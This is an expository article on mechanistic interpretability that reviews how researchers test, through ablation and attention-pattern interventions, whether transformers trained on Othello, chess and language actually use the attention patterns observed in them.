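# Do Transformers Use the Attention Patterns Found in Them? Evidence from Ablation in Games and Synthetic Tasks

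## Attention patterns and what it means for a model to use one

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence, such as the words of a text or the moves of a game, and makes predictions from it. Units called attention heads move information between positions in the sequence. Each head computes a table of weights, called its attention pattern, that determines how much information each position receives from every other position. When researchers view these tables in models trained on games, the patterns often look meaningful. For example, one head puts its weight on the squares a knight could reach, and another attends only to one player's moves.

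An attention pattern found in a trained model may drive the model's answers, or it may be a by-product of training that nothing later in the network depends on. Researchers test this by ablation: they disable or overwrite part of the model and measure how its behaviour changes. Games and small artificial tasks suit this work because their rules are fixed and the correct answer is usually easy to check.

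### How a game becomes a sequence

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and every move must sandwich at least one opposing disc, which then changes colour. Four discs start in the centre, leaving 60 tiles to play on. Each tile is one token, the unit of a transformer's input, so a game is a sequence of at most 60 tokens from a vocabulary of 60. The model receives only this sequence, without the board, the disc colours or the rules.

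At each point in a game, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the move that followed. The larger of the two training sets held 20 million games of random legal moves. Random play has no strategy to learn, so the model ends up predicting a uniform distribution over the legal moves, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). Its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorizing whole games cannot explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training set.

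Othello-GPT has eight layers with eight attention heads each. The token at move 30 represents a single tile, but the legal next moves depend on all the moves so far. The model can only get information from earlier moves through those heads.

Chess models can use a different layout. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network inside the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which receives one board state, with the 64 squares as its 64 positions, and returns a probability for each legal move. An attention entry (one weight in the table) links two squares in Leela, rather than two moves as in Othello-GPT. Information can flow in both directions between Leela's squares, whereas in Othello-GPT it flows only from earlier moves to later ones. Leela scores each move using only the final vectors at the square the piece leaves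 and the square where it lands. The network has 15 layers of 24 heads. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains that it learned from games the engine played against itself, with a tree search choosing the moves.

### One attention head, step by step

Each position has a vector called the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the input at that position, and each layer adds its output to it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes the vector at any layer as the sum of the initial encoding and the outputs of all earlier attention layers and MLPs (blocks that process each position separately). We write x_i for the vector at position i.

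1. It multiplies each x_i by three learned matrices, which gives a query q_i, a key k_i and a value vector v_i.
2. For a receiving position i and a source position j, it takes the dot product of q_i and k_j and divides by √d, where d is the length of those two vectors. The result is a score. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, included the division because large dot products were suspected of stalling training.
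3. The softmax function turns the scores for position i into weights A_ij. It exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so the weights are positive and sum to one.
4. The head adds up the value vectors in those proportions: r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j.
5. The layer multiplies the results of all its heads by one more matrix, the output projection W_O, and adds the product to the residual stream.

With queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the pattern is

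A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)

and the head's result is AV. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that step 5 is equivalent to giving each head its own slice of W_O and summing the products, so that heads in a layer work independently and their contributions add. They also drew out the point on which most of the later experiments turn. The choice of which positions to move information from is separable from the choice of what to move. The pattern A settles the source, and the value vectors, together with W_O, settle the content.

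A source can receive a large attention weight and still contribute little to the output. Suppose d is 4 and a position attends to three sources with dot products 4, 2 and 0. Dividing by √d gives scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the softmax turns these into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the value vectors are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 10), the output is (0.24, 0.90). Most of this comes from the third source, even though it has the smallest weight. The first source has the largest weight but adds nothing because its value vector is zero.

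This also happens in real models such as BERT, a language model whose heads put very large weights on a separator token that has no meaning of its own. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured the length of each weighted vector after the value and output matrices had been applied, and found that the separator contributed little. When its weight was larger, its vector before weighting tended to be shorter (rank correlation −0.69), so the two tended to cancel.

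This happens because the softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, so when a head has nothing to contribute, its weight must still go somewhere harmless. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) studies a task in which the model must act when a trigger appears and otherwise do nothing. It proves that any single-layer softmax model that solves the task with vanishing error must place nearly all its attention on one fixed token, a "sink", at every position without a trigger. A model that uses ReLU instead of softmax solves the task without a sink. A lemma in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) shows that a head with a perfect sink writes exactly nothing only if the sink's value vector is zero, and a head trained on a similar task did learn a sink value close to zero. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) lists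 several ways to detect such heads, including measuring the length of a head's output, which identifies inactive heads that a picture of the attention weights would miss.

### Information that can be read and information that is in use

Besides reading attention patterns, researchers study models with probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some fact from a model's internal activations while the model stays frozen. Li and colleagues trained probes on the residual stream of Othello-GPT to predict whether each tile was black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" gives an error rate of about 47%. Linear probes, which only weight and add the activations, had error rates of at least 20.4%, not much better than the 26.7% for linear probes on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7%, compared with 26.2% at the same depth in the untrained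 network.

Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT's representation of the board was nonlinear. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) overturned this conclusion by changing the labels. Othello-GPT encodes each tile as mine, yours or empty, relative to the player at that move, and a linear probe can read these labels. A linear probe fails on black and white labels because black is "mine" at one move and "yours" at the next. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researcher looked for the wrong variable.

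A successful probe is also weaker evidence than it looks. Barez and colleagues give several reasons: the fact may be left over from earlier processing and play no further part, the probe may be detecting something that merely correlates with the fact, or a flexible enough probe may compute the fact itself from other information in the activations. The untrained Othello network illustrates the last two. It has computed nothing about the board, yet probes still beat the constant guess by some 20 percentage points, because even random weights preserve traces of the moves. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) makes the same observation about language models, where a cue can be easy to read simply because its tokens are in the context. One partial remedy is a control task, in which the probe learns random labels. Subtracting its accuracy on this task from its accuracy on the real labels gives a measure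 called selectivity. This guards against an overpowered probe but doesn't show whether the model depends on the fact. A model can hold a good deal of information that its answer doesn't depend on; *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that the residual stream holds more than the output does.

Only interference with the model can close that gap. One method, amnesic probing, takes the direction w along which a probe reads a fact and subtracts from the activation h its component along w:

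h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

If the model does worse after the subtraction, and the subtraction removed nothing else important, then the model was using the fact. If nothing changes, a second copy of the information may have replaced the one removed. Li and colleagues instead edited the activations until the probe decoded a different board. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board, which is much better evidence of use than any error rate.

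The same caution applies to attention patterns. A pattern that falls on the opponent's moves shows that the network has computed enough to pick out those positions, but does not by itself show that the network uses the pattern. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces how researchers first treated attention patterns as explanations and then, after a dispute in 2019, separated plausibility (the explanation makes sense to a human) from faithfulness (it correctly predicts what happens when someone intervenes).

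### Three questions about one head

The question "Does the model use this attention pattern?" combines three questions: whether the model needs the head, whether it needs the head's pattern, and whether the feature that people named in the pattern is what matters.

A model can depend on an attention head without using the head's attention pattern, even when that pattern looks tidy. Suppose a head in an Othello model spreads its weight equally over the opponent's earlier moves and gives the player's own moves none, but its value vector is the same vector c at every position. Its output is Σ_j A_ij c, which always equals c because the weights sum to one. The later layers were trained with this constant present, so deleting the head may ruin the predictions. Replacing its pattern with equal weights everywhere, or with a pattern from another game, changes nothing.

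Suppose instead that the value vectors identify the tiles. Overwriting the pattern now mixes the player's own tiles into the sum, so later layers receive the wrong information and predictions get worse. The model's predictions therefore depend on the pattern, but the label "opponent's moves" could still be wrong. As long as the players alternate, the opponent's moves are every second position counting back from the latest, and a head that responds only to distance would produce the same table. The tables would differ only in games where a player has no legal move and must pass, because the 60-token vocabulary has no token for a pass and the other player's two moves appear in a row. An experimenter who never looks at such games will find that the pattern matters but may misidentify the feature that produces it.

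With attention sinks, a model can need a head's attention pattern even when it does not need the head. The language model Llama 2-7B contains a head that is active on computer code but attends to the first token on ordinary text. If the value vector at that token is close to zero, deleting the head on ordinary text has almost no effect. Spreading its attention evenly, however, would make the head write an average of value vectors that it normally ignores. Performance could drop as a result, but the drop would not mean that the original pattern had been retrieving useful information.

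### Necessary, sufficient and task-specific

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears without it, sufficient if the behaviour survives with that component alone, and specific to a task if removing it harms that task and leaves others mostly intact. The component can be a head, a pattern or a single attention entry. Barez and colleagues turn the definitions into scores. Let M be average performance on the task:

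necessity = 1 − M(component removed) / M(intact model)

sufficiency = M(everything else removed) / M(intact model)

specificity = |effect on the target task| / sum of |effects| on the target and control tasks

If removing a head lowers accuracy on the target task from 0.90 to 0.30, its necessity is 0.67. If the same removal lowers accuracy on the only control task by 0.20, compared with 0.60 on the target, its specificity is 0.75. These scores can depend on what replaces the missing activation, since zero, an average and a value from another input can give different results. The ratios are also based on the assumption that total failure means zero accuracy. On a task where guessing is right half the time, a head whose removal reduces a perfect model to guessing has a necessity of only 0.5. Specificity also depends on which control tasks the researcher chose.

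Redundancy is a bigger problem than any of these. Kadem and Zheng describe the basic case, in which two heads do the same job, so removing either one has little effect but removing both has a large one. A low necessity score for one head is therefore weak evidence about whether the head takes part in the computation when it is present. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit, a set of components proposed as the mechanism of a behaviour, is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically accounts for 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour.

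### From correlation to mechanism

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, arranges the possible claims about a component as a ladder. Applied to the imaginary Othello head, it looks like this:

| Claim | What researchers would have to show |
|---|---|
| Correlation | The head's weights fall mostly on the opponent's moves |
| Decodability | A probe can read the opponent's tiles from the head's output |
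| Intervention effect | Disabling the head, or overwriting its pattern, makes legal moves less probable |
| Specific causal contribution | The damage exceeds what comparable heads cause, and is greater on this task than on control tasks |
| Mechanistic role | What the head reads, what it writes, and how later layers turn that into a prediction |

Evidence for a weaker claim does not establish a stronger one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains why using Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, which separates observing that two things go together from changing one and watching the other. Correlation and decodability are both observations, so something earlier in the network could produce both the pattern and the right answer without the pattern affecting the answer. An ablation rules that out, but only for the edit and inputs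 tested. It does not show that the researchers have found the mechanism, or that there is only one.

In the language model GPT-2 small, Huang picked the five heads whose removal most damaged a simple copying task, then tested them on fresh examples. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for heads drawn at random, which is a solid intervention effect. But when Huang subtracted the damage that removing the same heads did to an arithmetic task, the remaining difference from random heads was uncertain (p = 0.078), and the evidence for it was weaker still in a larger run (p = 0.274). Huang therefore claims an intervention effect for these heads, but not a specific contribution to copying.

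Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten interpretability papers and found none with a section stating the assumptions under which its evidence would support a causal claim. The papers still offered results, including ablation effects, as support for causal claims.

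## Ways to disable a head or change its attention pattern

An experimenter can overwrite either a head's result r_i, which is the weighted sum of value vectors at position i, or the weights A_ij in that sum. Overwriting the result removes everything the head contributes, which tests whether the model needs the head. Overwriting only the weights leaves the value vectors in place, which tests whether the model needs the pattern. To test whether a feature people identified in the pattern is what matters, the experimenter needs a replacement pattern that either keeps that feature and little else, or removes it and changes little else.

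### Replacing a head's output

Let r_i(x) be the head's result at position i on input x, and r̃_i(x) the value that replaces it. The three common choices are:

- **Zero ablation:** r̃_i(x) = 0
- **Mean ablation:** r̃_i(x) = the average of r_i(x′) over many inputs x′
- **Resample ablation:** r̃_i(x) = r_i(x′), for one input x′ picked at random

The rest of the network then runs as usual on x. In all three cases the replacement carries no information about x, and Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call any such method a total ablation. Counterfactual ablation is only partial. It takes the replacement from an altered copy of x, such as the same sentence with different names, and the copy still shares most of its content with x. (Activation patching performs the same kind of swap in order to find out what information an activation carries.)

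Zero and mean ablation can give different results for the same head. If a head writes the same vector on every input, mean ablation replaces that vector with itself and changes nothing, while zero ablation removes a vector that later layers have always received. Zero ablation therefore tests whether the model depends on what the head writes, including any constant part, while mean ablation tests only whether it depends on the part that varies with the input.

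Li and Janson computed the mean over 20,000 prompts, separately for each position. They pooled the last positions because only the longest prompts reach them, so a separate mean for each could reveal which prompt the model was processing. When zeroing heads, they left the constant start token alone because heads often read from it when nothing else in the sequence stands out. They also replaced each head's output before the output projection W_O, so the new value can only affect the part of the residual stream that the head normally writes to.

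### Full and pattern-preserving ablation

Removing a head also changes what later heads attend to, because they compute their queries and keys from the residual stream. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, separated the two effects. Their full ablation sets the head's result to zero and lets everything downstream change. Their pattern-preserving ablation takes two runs:

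1. Run the intact model on x, save the attention patterns of all heads and discard the predictions.
2. Run the model on x again with the chosen head's result set to zero, and force every head to use its saved pattern.

In the second run, later heads keep their original attention patterns, and only the content they pick up can change. A full ablation tests whether the model depends on the head for any purpose, while the pattern-preserving version tests whether it depends on the head for anything besides its effect on later attention patterns.

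The difference matters for induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. An induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer that records, at each position, which token came just before. Removing the earlier head completely stops the induction head from attending to the right token. A pattern-preserving ablation of the earlier head keeps the induction head's original attention pattern, so it still attends to the right token. This method could therefore make the earlier head seem unimportant to induction, even though induction depends on it.

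Freezing the attention patterns simplifies the arithmetic in a model built only from attention layers. The predictions are then a sum of terms (apart from a normalisation step), and ablating a head subtracts exactly the terms that pass through it. This does not hold in models with MLPs. Olsson and colleagues point out that removing a head can shift an MLP's inputs enough to disrupt its neurons, even if the head had no meaningful role. An MLP may also rely on two heads but work reasonably well with either one alone.

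Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, used a similar method to test whether particular heads make a language model worse at predicting human reading times. They set all the attention weights of one head to zero, which makes its weighted sum zero, and kept the original attention of all the other heads. Removing induction heads improved the fit to reading times for some models and reading data, but the results were mixed, and Aoyama and Wilcox concluded that specific heads could not explain the decline in fit.

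### Masking, entry zeroing and flattening

Masking forbids a position from attending to a chosen source. The experimenter sets the score for that attention entry to minus infinity before the softmax. Since e^(−∞) = 0, the entry gets no weight, and the softmax shares out the full weight of one among the remaining sources. *Back to the Question* (2026), which applies masking to models that take images and text, describes all other attention connections as unchanged. Their scores are unchanged, but their weights go up. The supplement to *WISH* (2026), a method for explaining vision-language models, derives by how much. Let Z be the sum of the exponentiated scores, so that source j contributes A_ij Z to it. Masking j leaves (1 − A_ij)Z, and every other source k ends up with the weight

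A′_ik = A_ik / (1 − A_ij)

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced the method as "attention knockout" in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They gave GPT-2 and GPT-J incomplete statements such as "Beats Music is owned by" and blocked attention from the last position to the subject's tokens in all heads at once, over a window of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking it in the middle-to-upper layers reduced the probability of the model's original answer by up to 60%. This tests the effect of attention between chosen positions rather than the pattern of any one head.

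Masking the direct link to a source position will also have little effect if an earlier layer has already copied the information to a third position, even though the answer depends on the source. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) studies a model that solves a symbolic reasoning task, and deals with this problem by blocking the final token from attending to a set of intermediate positions in both of the last two layers at once.

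Entry zeroing sets A_ij to zero after the softmax and does not rescale the other weights. The head's result becomes r_i − A_ij v_j, so the edit subtracts exactly what source j contributed. The drawback is that the remaining weights add up to only 1 − A_ij. Researchers do not always make clear which edit they used. For example, Geva and colleagues describe "zeroing-out" attention edges, and only their formula shows that they made the edit before the softmax.

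Flattening replaces the whole row with equal weights, A′_ij = 1/n, where n is the number of positions that position i can attend to. The total weight stays at one. At move 30 in Othello-GPT n is 30, and in Leela it is always 64.

These methods can give very different results. Suppose a head attends to three sources with weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The table gives its output under each method when the sources hold the values 2, −1 and 0, and when all three hold the value 1. The last row uses a pattern from another input, which is made up for this example.

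| Intervention | Weights used | Output, values 2, −1, 0 | Output, values 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Remove the head (zero ablation) | none | 0 | 0 |
| Zero the first entry | 0, 0.2, 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Mask the first entry | 0, 0.67, 0.33 | −0.67 | 1 |
| Flatten | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Pattern from another input | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | −0.3 | 1 |

Every edit changes the output when the values are unequal. When they are equal, masking, flattening and using the borrowed pattern don't change the output, but removing the head still takes away the 1. Like the imaginary Othello head with identical value vectors, this head can affect the output even though its pattern doesn't.

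In the last column, entry zeroing lowers the output to 0.3 only because it lowers the total weight from 1 to 0.3. An experimenter who used entry zeroing without also running masking could wrongly conclude that the model needs to attend to the first source, when any other source would have served equally well.

The effect of flattening on the head's output has a simple form. Let v̄ be the plain average of the value vectors. Then

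change in output = −Σ_j (A_ij − 1/n)(v_j − v̄)

The sum is zero if the weights are equal or the values are all the same. It can also be zero when both vary, if they are uncorrelated. In each case, equal weights would give the same head output on that input, however tidy the pattern looks. A non-zero sum doesn't show that the model uses the pattern, because the difference may not affect later layers.

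### Fixed rules and rules that depend on the input

Flattening destroys two things at once. One head may always attend to the previous position, whatever the input. Another may attend to whichever earlier move captured a particular disc. Both would suffer from flattening, but only the second head has to adapt its pattern to the game. An averaged pattern separates them. The experimenter records the head's pattern on many inputs, averages each entry, and uses the result on every input:

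C_ij = average of A_ij(x′) over many inputs x′

For the head that always attends one position back, C is identical to the original pattern, so the substitution has no effect. For the head that follows captures, C spreads attention over all the positions where captures tend to happen, so the head no longer attends specifically to the capture in the current game.

*How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (Hassid, Peng and colleagues, 2022) did this to every head of six pretrained language models from the BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa families. Performance on six tasks fell by an average of 8% relative to the original models. The paper also compared the averaged patterns with cruder substitutes on one of the RoBERTa models. Two tasks show the contrast well: judging whether a sentence is grammatical, which is scored by a correlation that is zero for guessing, and picking out names in a text.

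| Pattern used in all heads | Grammaticality | Finding names |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Averaged over inputs | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| Fixed, weaker with distance | 0.08 | 0.77 |
| Each token attends only to itself | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| All weights zero | 0.09 | 0.57 |

For finding names, setting all the weights to zero lowers performance by 0.35, but freezing the patterns at their averages lowers it by only 0.03. The model needs its heads for this task, with patterns close to the ones it learned, but those patterns hardly have to respond to the input. For grammaticality judgements, using the averaged patterns lowers performance by 0.16, compared with 0.38 when all weights are zero. The averages work as well as they do partly because about 90% of them had a diagonal shape, with tokens attending mostly to themselves or their neighbours.

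These figures probably understate the damage, because Hassid and colleagues trained a new classifier on top of each altered model, and it could learn to work around some of the loss. An ablation in a game model normally leaves the original output layer in place. They also found that models that performed better before the change lost more, so the small average drop may not carry over to stronger models.

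It is also useful to test a pattern that the head produced for a single other input, A′_ij = A_ij(x′), because averaging many sharp patterns gives a diffuse one that the head may never produce. If performance falls with the average but not with each of several single-input patterns, the diffuseness is a more likely cause than the loss of input-dependent routing.

Averaging can also test whether a pattern's label is right. For example, the hypothetical Othello head might track the opponent's moves or only distance, and the two look the same until a player passes. After a pass, a head that tracks the opponent's moves would shift its weights, but the averaged pattern would not. If using the averaged pattern harms predictions after a pass but not in games without one, the model is using something beyond distance.

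A more direct way to test a label is to write the pattern by hand. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported such a test in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. His group worked with two-layer models made only of attention. They replaced a head's pattern with an idealised one and measured how much of the harm from removing the head this undid. In terms of the loss L, the error that training reduces:

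share recovered = (L_removed − L_idealised) / (L_removed − L_intact)

For a head labelled as attending to the previous token, a pattern that did exactly that recovered 99%, so the label accounts for nearly everything the pattern does for the model. For an induction head, a pattern that attended to the first token and to whatever had followed exact earlier matches of the current token recovered about 65%. Extending the rule to matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10%. "Induction" was therefore a good but incomplete description of that head, and a picture of its attention weights could not have shown this so precisely.

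### States the model never met in training

An ablated model may fail because it lacks something it needs, or because the replacement disrupts the later layers. How this disruption occurs depends on the method. Softmax weights always sum to one, a constraint that *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) also stresses. Entry zeroing breaks this constraint, so the later layers may receive an output that is too small in a way that never occurred in training. Masking keeps the total at one but can magnify negligible weights. If the masked source held 0.99 of the weight, all the others grow a hundredfold.

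Flattening a head's attention pattern is riskier than averaging it when the head relies on an attention sink. In the trigger task from *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, a trained one-layer model put nearly the same weight on its sink across 1,000 test examples, so a pattern averaged over them would keep the head idle.

Replacing a head's output has similar problems. A mean output over many Othello games may not correspond to any possible board, and a resampled output comes from a real board that conflicts with the one represented in the rest of the network. Li and Janson divide the resulting damage into deletion, the loss of information about the input, and spoofing, the insertion of misleading information. They illustrate the difference with a model that has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. Without that component's information,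 the model can at best give each answer a probability of one half, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. If the experimenter inserts the component's value from the other input, the model gives the wrong answer a probability of one, and its loss is infinite.

An ablation can't realistically keep the model in a familiar state. The parts of a network depend so closely on each other that the value of one neuron can usually be worked out from the rest of its layer, so changing almost anything creates a combination that never occurs naturally. Li and Janson argue that this does no harm if the later layers treat the new value like the old one. Ablations should avoid spoofing, in which the new value gives later layers false information about the input. Even an ordinary value taken from another input can cause this.

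Their remedy, optimal ablation, replaces the component with whichever constant does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average over x of L(M(x; a), M(x))

Here M(x) is the intact model's prediction, M(x; a) is its prediction with the component held at a, and L measures the difference between the two predictions. They search for a* by gradient descent, starting from the mean. No total ablation can do less damage on average than holding the component at a*. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its expected loss is an average of their losses and cannot be lower than the loss of the best constant. Any extra damage from another total ablation must therefore come from spoofing.

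Li and Janson tested this on the 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small. In the task, one of two people gives something to the other, and the model completes the sentence by naming the recipient. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. By this measure, most of the damage found by the usual methods came from the replacement itself. The ranking of components also depended on the method. The ranking from optimal ablation had a correlation of 0.907 with the ranking from a careful counterfactual ablation that swapped the names, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation.

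The choice of replacement method matters even more in tests of sufficiency, where the experimenter replaces everything outside a proposed circuit at once. Researchers had worked out a circuit for this task by hand. It looked poor under the older replacement methods, because a search algorithm found circuits with fewer connections and about 85% less loss. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss than the hand-built one.

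Optimal ablation also has limits. If a component always sends a definite signal, there may be no constant that later layers would treat as "no information". The search for the best constant could also activate a mechanism that the intact model never uses, although Li and Janson think this is unlikely for complex tasks. Like mean ablation, optimal ablation doesn't measure a component's constant contribution. In the example where all values are 1, the best constant is 1, so the measured damage is zero even if the model would fail without that contribution.

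Another option is to train the model with dropout, which randomly sets activations to zero so that later layers learn to treat zero as a missing signal. Zero ablation then measures the effect of removing a head more accurately, but in a different model from the original. Dropout also encourages the network to spread the same work over many components, which makes the role of each one harder to isolate.

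For attention patterns, the closest counterpart to optimal ablation is a fixed pattern tuned for the task. Hassid and colleagues tried this by training their fixed patterns together with the classifier. When they started from the average patterns, training raised the grammaticality score from 0.31 to 0.34 and left the score for finding names at 0.89, so the untrained averages were already close to the best fixed pattern they found. When they started from the pattern that weakens with distance, the scores reached only 0.08 for grammaticality and 0.78 for finding names, even after training.

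## Attention patterns observed in game-playing models

Researchers usually choose which heads to ablate by first looking at attention patterns. Game-playing models have many patterns to inspect. Jenner and colleagues, for example, looked at Leela's patterns on random positions and counted 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads among its 360 heads. Most work on attention patterns in game-playing models has been on Othello-GPT, and hardly any of it involved changing a head or a pattern.

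### Othello heads that follow one player

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* reported that some of Othello-GPT's heads attend only to one player's moves. In the first layer, heads 4 and 7 attend to "my" moves and heads 1, 3 and 8 attend to "yours". In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) then sorted the heads of an eight-layer, eight-head model into types. Besides heads for each player's moves, they found first-token heads, which attend to the game's first move, and last-token heads, which attend to one of the two most recent moves. The table gives each type's share of a layer's heads, in rounded percentages.

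| Layer | Mine | Theirs | First token | Last token | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 87 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 62 | 25 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| 6 | 50 | 38 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| 7 | 10 | 12 | 29 | 0 | 49 |
| 8 | 0 | 26 | 26 | 23 | 24 |

"Mine" and "theirs" heads make up about 85% of the heads in the first six layers but only a quarter of those in the last two. The early ones spread their attention over the whole game, while the later ones concentrate on recent moves. Hazineh and colleagues suspect that the model has largely computed the board state by layer 5. They tested this by editing the board state encoded in the model, but they did not disable any heads or change any attention patterns.

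Papers on Othello models define the label "mine" differently. Hazineh and colleagues use it for the player about to move. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024), which studies a smaller, six-layer Othello model, uses it for the player who has just moved. A head that looks one, three and five moves back from the latest move is therefore a "mine" head under one convention and an "opponent" head under the other. The attention patterns directly show only that the head attends to every second position.

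He and colleagues also investigated why such a head attends to particular positions. They used dictionary learning, which writes each activation as a sum of a few learned directions called features, to break one large attention score, from token 14 to token 13, into contributions from pairs of features. The largest contributions came from the encodings of the two positions and from features recording which colour had made each move. This is consistent with a head whose attention depends on which player made each move. But position alone could produce the same stripes as long as nobody passes, and the analysis did not separate the two explanations. It also left out the softmax, so it explains why one score was high but not why that source token received more attention than the others.

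Hazineh and colleagues found the same alternating heads in a one-layer model. A linear probe could read the board from that model too, but when they edited the model's internal representation of the board, its predicted moves did not change to match. The alternating pattern therefore appears even in a model that shows no sign of using the board the pattern is supposed to help compute.

### Patterns that hardly change between games

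A later analysis of Othello-GPT recorded its attention patterns over 200 games and found them almost constant, with a variance of 0.0007 averaged over the heads. If each head's pattern barely changes from game to game, the information that differs between games must be carried mainly by the value vectors.

A variance of 0.0007 is larger than it looks, though, because it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.026. At move 30, a head that splits its attention equally over every second move gives each of those moves a weight of about 0.067, so a typical deviation would be 40% of that weight. The figure is also an average, so a few heads could vary a lot even if most barely vary.

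Substituting averaged patterns would show whether Othello-GPT needs patterns that adapt to the game, but none of the Othello analyses described here tried it.

Some Othello heads are less rigid. In a model trained on a 6×6 board, one third-layer head attends to the move on square D5 wherever it occurs in the game, or to the first position if nobody has played there yet. More than half the variance in the head's output lies along the direction that encodes whether D5 is empty. The head appears to have a precise function, but a probe could already identify the empty squares with 99.99% accuracy one layer earlier. Nobody ablated the head, so the model may depend on it, or the head may only repeat information the model already has.

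### Copying colours and applying local rules

Othello-GPT has to assemble the board at each position from partly finished boards that its heads fetch from earlier positions. It has only eight layers, so it can't update the board after every move, as a person following the game would. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* points out that a transformer would need as many layers as there are moves to do that.

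One of He and colleagues' examples shows what this fetching looks like. White has just played move 8 and captured the disc on c-3. In the third layer, a feature at move 8 records the colours of six nearby tiles, and its three largest contributions come from three different moves:

- From move 6, also White's, one head copies the information that d-2 is "mine". It is still White's, so the label stays the same.
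- From move 7, which was Black's, a second head copies three tiles marked "mine". They are Black's, so they become "the opponent's" at move 8.
- From move 8 itself, the first head copies the information that c-3 has just become "mine".

In each case a single head accounted for slightly more than the whole net contribution, and the other heads together contributed almost nothing. The three contributions together explained only a small part of the feature's activation. He and colleagues say that most of the rest came from features with the same or nearly the same meaning. They took the attention patterns as given and broke down the result on one input, so their analysis does not show what would happen if either head were removed.

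The later analysis that found the near-constant patterns proposed this kind of copying as a general mechanism. In this account, heads copy each tile's colour from earlier positions, swapping "mine" and "yours" when the two positions belong to different players. They give recent moves more weight and write a colour more strongly if the move had just flipped the tile, so the weighted sum favours the colour the tile took when it last changed. In one game, the model represented D3 as white at position 18, although Black had captured it at position 16. Information copied from position 16 corrected the mistake at position 19.

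To test the proposal on 64,000 games, the researcher reduced the residual stream to its average and the directions for "mine", "yours" and "flipped", then passed the result through an attention layer. A probe read the colours of the occupied tiles from the layer's output. Its readings matched those from the unaltered layer 81.8% of the time, and up to 97% for some combinations of layer, position and tile. With the "flipped" direction alone, they still matched 76.8% of the time. The proposal therefore describes much of what the attention layers write, but the test doesn't show how much the model's moves depend on that output.

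Working out whether a square is empty is simpler, because a square that has been played on never becomes empty again. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* traces how five first-layer heads carry information about which squares have been played on. One head takes this information mainly from one move back, another from two moves back, and the other three cover the rest of the game. *Emergent Linear Representations* had sorted these same five heads by player, so a head can easily fit both a "player" label and a "distance" label. The note multiplies attention weights by value vectors to find what each head contributes, and ablates nothing. *Emergent Linear Representations* instead changed the input, comparing 4,569 games containing the move A4 with legal versions that had another move in its place. Which heads signaled that A4 was filled depended on which player had moved there. This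 is good evidence that the heads carry the information, but the experiment did not alter the heads themselves.

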